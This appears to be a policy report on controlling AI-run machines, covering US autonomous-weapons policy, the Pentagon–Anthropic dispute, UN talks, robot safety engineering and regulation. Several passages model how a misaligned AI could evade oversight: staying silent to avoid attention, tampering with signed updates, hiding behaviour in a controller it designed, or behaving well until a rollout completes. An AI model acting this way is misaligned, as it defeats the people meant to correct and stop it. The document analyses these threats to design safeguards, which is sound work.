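The United States' main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version permits these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by choosing where, when and against what to activate a weapon, without approving each strike. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before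 use. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including human-supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department can change the directive without Congress's approval.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may restrict military use of its AI beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Amodei (2026) notes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the military was already using Claude extensively, for work such as intelligence analysis. But Anthropic's contracts and Claude's safeguards excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.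 Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "any lawful purpose".

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues mainly that today's most advanced AI systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That argument would weaken as models improved. He also accepts that the military makes military decisions, and describes Anthropic's two exclusions as broad categories of use that don't interfere with operations.

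The Pentagon objected to a company deciding which lawful missions its product would support. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that Anthropic's limits could jeopardise operations and put troops at risk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). DW reports that he also denied that the military wanted AI weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the disagreement was more about who sets the limit than about any planned weapon. It still had practical consequences, because Directive 3000.09 permits some autonomous weapons and "any lawful purpose" would cover them.

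Anthropic refused to give in by the deadline of 27 February. In March the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department. The company challenged the label in two courts. In August a judge in California threw out a similar label that rested on another statute, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that its motives were irrelevant.

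Anthropic has asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach any contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

A restriction inside a model can block a use that every officer in the chain of command has approved. This guards against a reckless government, but a company could also disable a legitimate operation by mistake or for its own reasons. If the ruling stands, other suppliers will have less reason to include such restrictions. Anthropic says the label has already cost it billions of dollars in business.

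### Two more years of talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting formal negotiations at the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November.

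The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts will spend two years developing an international instrument and may recommend making it binding. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States also opposed binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty. Ukraine was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one, even though jamming gives it a strong reason to make its weapons more autonomous.

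The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest.

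In the meantime, the ordinary laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. But these laws set no limit on how many drones one person may supervise and no minimum time for that person to decide. In October, 163 states voted in a UN committee in favor of negotiating an instrument. They could draw up a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997, but it wouldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

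### Who gains by removing the person

Waymo has one assistant for every 43 cars, about 98% fewer people than one driver per car, so it has already made most of the available savings on labour. Doubling its assistants to 140 would still leave one for every 21 cars. The company could therefore probably afford a much larger reserve for emergencies, and regulators could require one without ruining the business. The remaining commercial reason to remove people is that waiting for them delays the cars.

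Armies gain more than robotaxi companies from removing the human operator. Hiring more operators can't restore a jammed communications link, or give a ship's crew more time when it may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile. A robotaxi can usually wait safely for a human's answer, though the ambulance case in San Francisco shows that waiting can cause harm. In both cases, much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people, such as patients, passers-by and civilians near a target.

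More staff and time also wouldn't help if the machine never requested assistance. A car doesn't send a request when it makes a mistake with high confidence, and a misaligned AI with a reason to avoid attention wouldn't send one either. Companies could have assistants check cars that haven't requested help, which would reveal common faults. But checking one ride in 100 at random would miss 99% of faults that affected only a single ride.

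## Safeguards and law for machines run by AI

A remote assistant can't correct a machine that never requests help, so robots also need limits that work when nobody is watching. Engineers have built such limits into factory machines for decades, mostly to protect workers from broken parts and honest mistakes. A hijacker or a misaligned AI is harder to guard against because it can search for a way around the limits.

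Adding a second, identical switch to a robot can protect against accidental failure much better than against an attack. If each switch fails once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same use only once in a million. But an attacker who can disable one switch by changing its software can probably disable the other in the same way, so the second adds almost no protection. A robot can therefore be very safe by ordinary engineering standards and still be easy to misuse.

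### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An emergency stop is usually a red button that locks when pressed and keeps the machine stopped until a person resets it. On a well-designed machine, the button opens an electrical circuit that the main software can't close, so it works whether the controller is faulty or hostile, provided someone can reach it. Some mobile robots use a wireless button and stop if they lose its signal, so jamming the signal could halt them but couldn't keep them running.

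Standards for machinery distinguish three ways of stopping:

| Category | What happens | Effect on a walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | It collapses |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, then lose power | It must reach a stable posture first |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest and keep their power | It can stay standing, but could also start moving again |

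ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, which both end with the motors off. That suits a fixed arm, because brakes hold it in place, but a humanoid falls. Suppose it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up. The fall releases up to

60 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 530 joules,

about 100 times the energy of a 10-kilogram robot arm moving at a metre a second. It also happens quickly. A stiff body of that height that is leaning by two degrees when its motors stop balancing it will be leaning by more than 25 degrees a second later. Cutting the power could therefore injure the person who pressed the button.

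ISO, the international standards organisation, is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively on legs or wheels. A study group at the engineering body IEEE has also called for common ways to classify humanoids and measure their stability. Instead of having the robot lose power immediately, designers could make it kneel or sit down first, lock its joints, or at least fall away from people.

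All of these need the balance software to keep working for another second or two, and a hostile controller could use that time. A hardware timer can limit that time by cutting the power after a fixed delay, whatever the software does. Designers can also separate balance from planning, as Figure does with System 0, a small network that receives no images or text. But they would still have to show that such a network can reliably lower the robot to the floor.

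Stopping in place can also be the wrong response. Vermeer and colleagues suggest an order of priorities for a malfunctioning robot: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go somewhere safe and wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land would have to crash where it could do the least harm. British rules already require drones to be able to land safely after a system failure or lost connection, according to Perlo and colleagues.

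### Limits on speed and force

A slower robot does less damage when it hits someone, because the energy of a moving part increases with the square of its speed. Factories have long limited robots to 250 millimetres a second while a person programs them at close range. At that speed, an arm has one sixteenth of the energy it has at one metre a second.

When a robot works next to people, designers also limit how hard it may press. A 2016 ISO specification sets limits for each part of the body, including 140 newtons for the hand and 65 for the face. Vermeer and colleagues suggest similar limits for homes, such as a weaker grip for robots that lift elderly people.

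If the limit on a robot's strength is a number in its main software, anyone who controls the software can raise it. A small motor imposes a limit that no software can remove, but the job may need more strength than is safe. For example, a robot that can lift an adult out of bed can also injure one, so designers can't make it harmless by choosing weaker motors.

### A separate safety controller

A safety controller can enforce limits on a robot's speed, position and force without relying on the main software. It is a small computer with its own sensors, or at least its own connections to them. It repeatedly checks the robot against these fixed limits and stops the motors if the robot exceeds one. The main software can request any movement, but it cannot prevent the controller from cutting power to the motors.

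These devices are simple so that engineers can analyse how they fail. Manufacturers often design them so that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a million hours. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a large neural network by examining its parts.

One common function is to keep a minimum distance from people. In simplified form, the distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_rT_r + B,

where v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the robot takes to stop and B the distance it covers while braking. Standards assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. For an arm moving at a metre a second that reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops within 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres, S is 1.1 metres. If a humanoid needs two seconds and half a metre to reach a stable posture, S is about 4 metres. A balancing robot may therefore need far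 more empty space around it than an arm does.

Researchers have also developed filters that adjust a robot's commands before it reaches a limit. Perlo and colleagues mention control barrier functions, which work like this. Let h be the distance to a forbidden area. The filter passes a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant. If α is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres a second from a metre away, but only at 0.2 from 10 centimetres, and at the boundary it may not approach at all. The guarantee is mathematical, but it depends on the filter knowing where the robot is and how it responds to commands.

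A separate safety controller protects against a hostile planner only if the planner can't reprogram it. In 2017 intruders planted malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were on a network the intruders could reach, and someone had left their physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. The plant shut down when the malware triggered a fault.

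Even a perfectly isolated safety controller checks only what it can measure. It can stop an arm that moves too fast but cannot detect whether the arm is pouring the right chemical, so a misaligned AI could do a great deal of harm with slow, gentle movements.

### Geofences and software updates

A geofence is a boundary that exists only in software, so it is easier to change than a wall or a locked gate. The robot works out its position, usually by satellite or from a map, and turns back at the edge. This prevents it from leaving the area by mistake, but an attacker can send false satellite signals or delete the boundary. The maker can also remove it, as the drone maker DJI did in January 2025 when it replaced many of its American no-fly zones with warnings that pilots could dismiss.

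Vermeer and colleagues propose putting radio transmitters at sensitive sites such as oil refineries, and requiring robots to carry receivers that respond to them. The boundary around a site would then not depend on every robot having an up-to-date map. But a hijacker could disconnect the receiver unless it was linked to the safety controller. Someone with a false transmitter could also drive robots away from where they were needed.

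Signed updates are meant to stop outsiders from installing their own software. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the update and signs it with a secret key. Before installing the update, the robot uses a matching public key to check that the maker signed it and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an attacker as long as the robot performs the check correctly, which Unitree's robots did not do.

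However, a signature shows who approved the software but doesn't prove that it is safe. In 2020 the American company SolarWinds learned that intruders had inserted malicious code into its network-management software before the company signed it. About 18,000 customers had installed the altered software. An AI system with access to a robot maker's development computers might do the same without stealing the signing key. Requiring several people to approve each release would make this harder, though they might not spot a fault hidden in a neural network.

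Vermeer and colleagues also propose that robots accept updates only while at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. Robots would get updates regularly because they have to charge, no update could cause a fault in the middle of a task, and an attacker couldn't send one by radio. But if the charging stations download updates from the internet, an attacker could still reach every robot through them. An owner who wanted to keep the robots and stations entirely offline would have to carry updates to the stations by hand, which would delay urgent security fixes.

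### Hardware that can't do more than the job

Leaving out a part is the safeguard that is hardest to defeat from a distance. Vermeer and colleagues borrow from computer security the principle of "least functionality", under which a system should have only the functions it needs. A floor-cleaning robot doesn't need hands, and a robot that follows a fixed route may not need a microphone, strong motors or a processor able to run a large AI model. Regulators could ask makers to justify each additional capability.

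Limiting a robot's hardware protects against faults, hijackers and misaligned AI alike, because new software can't give a robot an arm. Someone standing next to it could still attach a tool, or the robot could push something dangerous. Limiting hardware also conflicts with the commercial case for humanoids, which is that one machine can do many jobs. A factory may find it cheaper to build a single powerful model and disable some features in software for each customer, but an attacker could enable them again.

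### European law

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. It covers physical dangers ranging from unsuitable materials to getting trapped inside a machine. According to Perlo and colleagues, it also addresses machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and bars machines from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks that could create a danger.

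Makers of most machines can assess their own products, but an independent body has to be involved when machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people in a robot's path. A maker can therefore avoid independent assessment by using AI to plan the work and a conventional safety controller to protect people. That is a sensible design, but it means nobody outside the company has to examine the AI that decides what the robot does.

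The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The version of the Omnibus that negotiators agreed in May also exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act and lets the European Commission add equivalent requirements under the Machinery Regulation. This removes some duplication, but few specific duties will apply to the planner in an industrial robot until the Commission writes them.

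Liability law has changed too. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that their updates introduce. The previous section describes the separate rules for vehicles and weapons.

### Standards and China's approach

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025 for the first time since 2011. The new version has more explicit requirements for safety functions, includes the force limits for robots that work beside people, and covers cyberattacks that could affect safety. It applies to factories, not homes. Following an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, though many customers require it.

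Perlo and colleagues say that even recently revised standards don't deal with robots that reason and act largely by themselves. Such standards assume that an engineer can list a robot's tasks in advance and assess each one's risks. That is reasonable for a welding arm, but the owner of a general-purpose humanoid may give it a new task every day.

China has so far also relied mainly on standards for humanoids. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a standards system for humanoids and embodied AI that includes a part on safety and ethics. Such a system is largely a plan for which standards to write. China has been stricter about updates to autonomous vehicles. Perlo and colleagues report that officials announced rules for over-the-air updates because companies could use the updates to conceal defects, and because the updates themselves could be faulty. Similar rules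 for humanoids would matter well beyond China, since Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids.

### The American import ban

The United States acted against foreign robots through its radio regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Companies need the commission's authorisation to import or sell almost any electronic device. In a notice on 28 July, the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, so new models can't get authorisation. The commission had no discretion, because it has to follow determinations by national security agencies.

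The agencies gave two reasons: dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security if supplies stopped, and attackers could use networked robots to spy on Americans or take control of the machines. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the agencies cited incidents including the exposed robot vacuums and the flaws in Unitree's robots. The agencies also restricted foreign power inverters the same day, partly because someone could switch them off remotely and threaten the electricity grid.

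According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, a covered robot moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) together with any docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls functions such as navigation. The software can run on the robot or remotely, and the definition explicitly includes an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Humanoids, quadrupeds, robot vacuums and robot lawnmowers are covered, but fixed industrial arms, medical robots, cars and aircraft are not. Separate restrictions apply to foreign drones.

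The ban has wide exemptions. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), people can keep using robots they already own, shops can keep selling previously authorised models, and the ban doesn't affect federal government purchases. It also exempts new models assembled in the United States if domestic parts make up more than 65% of their component costs. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029, according to Mondaq, although K&L Gates gives 70%.

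Otherwise, the maker can ask the Department of War for a conditional approval, which requires a plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists seven companies whose robots had approval by late October. They include a Californian maker of floor cleaners and a South Korean company whose approval covers all its automated guided vehicles.

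Older models can receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. Foreign makers can therefore still send new software to robots in American homes, which is the route that Vermeer and colleagues worry about most. But without updates, owners couldn't fix the flaws that researchers have already published. Hardware changes need a waiver, and the commission granted the first one for a robot in the autumn, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

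The ban names no country, but Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* describes it as widely understood to target China. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* predicted that it would strain U.S.-China relations before Xi Jinping's planned visit in September. Beijing has long objected that Washington stretches national security to shut out Chinese companies. That objection has some force because the ban depends on where a robot is built, not on a security test. A well-protected Chinese robot would need an exemption, while an American robot that accepted forged updates could still be sold.

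The agencies' concern about supply doesn't depend on whether the robots are secure, so the ban makes more sense as industrial policy than as a safeguard against hijacking. It could also slow American robotics. Founders told reporters that reaching 65% is nearly impossible because many motors and sensors are too expensive, slow to arrive or unavailable in the United States. Employees have reportedly carried parts from China in their luggage. Two American makers, Agility Robotics and Nori Robotics, welcomed the protection from cheaper competitors. Researchers may also lose access to foreign robots, since the commission has proposed cutting the number that a company can import for research from 4,000 to 40.

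### Banning general AI from robot controllers

Vermeer and colleagues consider a ban based on what a robot can do. Their strictest proposal would bar artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, from the software that controls mobile robots. The robots would use narrower AI for navigation and their assigned tasks. An AGI also couldn't write or download a robot's control software unless a human directly authorised it.

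This ban would stop a capable hijacked model from running on the robot itself, but it would have gaps. There is no agreed threshold for AGI, so a company could claim that its model falls just short. Vermeer and colleagues warn that makers might comply with the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. Their proposal would also let an AGI design the narrow controller. A person would then have to authorise a network whose workings they probably couldn't read, and a misaligned AGI might have hidden something in it. If the ban covered only controllers, a general model in a data centre could still give the robot instructions through an authorised connection.

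The ban would also remove much of robots' value. A less capable robot might still pay for itself, as in the earlier payback example, but owners would have a strong reason to evade the ban, and countries without a ban would have an advantage.

Vermeer and colleagues think few, if any, options would restrict combinations of capabilities without harming competitiveness. They also expect enforcement to be difficult, because criminals would ignore a ban and inspectors couldn't keep up with the number of robots. If a country had 500 inspectors who each examined two robots a day for 220 days a year, they would check 220,000 robots. That is about 2% of the ten million humanoids a year that Epoch AI considers an ambitious but plausible level of world production. Testing one example of each model takes far less work, but inspectors would learn little from it about a robot whose software has since changed.

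Under their proposals, robots would ignore wireless signals except from authorised sources, but would also need receivers for human control, geofences and remote shutdown. These aims are in tension because each receiver gives attackers another possible way in. The risk is smaller if the shutdown receiver is a separate device that can only stop the robot, because an attacker who took it over could cause disruption but couldn't steer the robot.

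For these reasons, Vermeer and colleagues prefer restrictions that depend on the setting. A robot vacuum would face few rules in an ordinary home, more on a military base, and a ban in the Oval Office. They would ban some things outright, such as civilian robots that carry weapons. They also want a permanent authority for robots, like those for aviation, and want governments to start now, while designs are still easy to change. This approach is more practical than a general ban on capable robots, but it would do less about the threat they consider worst, because a hijacker can move a mobile robot out of the setting where it was allowed.

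Several engineering safeguards, including a hard-wired stop, an isolated safety controller and properly checked signatures, don't reduce what a robot can do for its owner. Governments could require them without first settling what counts as AGI.

### Gaps in certification and monitoring

Perlo and colleagues compared the laws of the United States, the EU and Britain in 2025 and found that rules for cars and drones were more developed than those for other robots. A car mostly stays on roads, so it is easier to specify the conditions it must handle than it is for a general-purpose robot, which might work in a kitchen, a school and a shop. Existing consumer-safety laboratories test things like materials and locks, and Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect them to assess a general-purpose robot. It is also unclear which regulator would be responsible.

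One proposal would require a robot to pass safety tests before public use, and its maker to publish how it was trained, where it is meant to operate and how it performed. Requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. But there are few reliable tests of how safely AI-run robots behave, so a certificate may not show that a robot is safe.

The rules for monitoring machines after sale are also unclear. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, whereas the AI Act requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call this contradictory, although a maker that keeps the data for a year satisfies both. More seriously, the regulation requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct a machine, but doesn't make clear whether this means steering it, sending it new software or something else,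 or who should do it. Perlo and colleagues also want robots to carry "black boxes" that record what the sensors detected and, if possible, the system's reasoning before an accident. The recordings would help investigators, but anyone who stole them would get detailed information about people's homes.

Responsibility for accidents is hard to assign when different companies supply the body and the AI. An owner might install a new model on an old robot, a combination neither maker may have tested. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 addresses this for cars by requiring an authorised entity, typically the manufacturer, to take responsibility for how the car drives itself. Perlo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for other robots. The EU's new liability directive partly addresses the problem, but it provides for compensation after an injury and doesn't specify who should have been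 watching the robot.

### When the model is only one part

Much current oversight of AI concerns the model. Developers test it for dangerous capabilities before release, train it to refuse harmful requests and restrict who can use it. Goemans and colleagues point out that this works only if developers can discover what people will later be able to do with the model. What people can do with a model in a robot depends on the robot's body, sensors and other software, and on where it works, and the model's developer may not control any of these.

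Perlo and colleagues accept that better models would help, but a safe model does not guarantee a safe robot. A model that behaves well in conversation can still misjudge the weight of a pan or receive a false reading from a sensor. Testing every combination of model, robot body and workplace is also expensive. Five models, 20 robot bodies and 10 kinds of workplace give 1,000 combinations, and each new version of a model adds another 200.

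Showing through testing that serious accidents are rare takes a long time. To be 95% confident that a robot causes fewer than one serious accident in a million hours, testers need about three million hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would take about four months to log those hours. If the maker then changes the model, the old result may no longer apply. A safety controller can stay the same when the model changes, so its certificate remains valid for the limits it enforces.

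An over-the-air update can also spread a fault to an entire fleet before anyone notices. Suppose a bad update causes one injury in every 1,000 hours a robot operates, and the maker takes an hour to notice and stop the robots. If the update is running on a fleet of 100,000 robots, about 100 people are hurt. If the maker tries it on 1% of the fleet first, the expected number is one. Releasing updates in stages is an easy way to limit the harm from accidental faults. It protects less well against a hostile system, which could behave well until the update had reached every robot.

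Robots that learn while they work may also begin to behave differently from one another, leaving a maker that tested one version with thousands of slightly different ones in use. Goemans and colleagues warn that a model that keeps learning can lose its safety training by accident, or because a user deliberately teaches it something harmful.

Goemans and colleagues list oversight of the cloud services that run many AI models as one measure that could supplement testing. That oversight wouldn't cover a model that runs on the robot itself. The maker can send such a robot an update that disables it, but only if the robot connects and accepts the update, and a hijacker would have good reason to block both. A compulsory shutdown receiver would be faster than switching off the robots one at a time, but it would give attackers a way to disable the whole fleet.

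Correcting a fault also does less good once a robot has acted on it. If a chatbot gives someone a dangerous instruction, the person may notice the mistake before acting. A robot can act on its own mistake in less than a second, and restoring the previous software won't heal an injury or remove a leaked chemical from a river.
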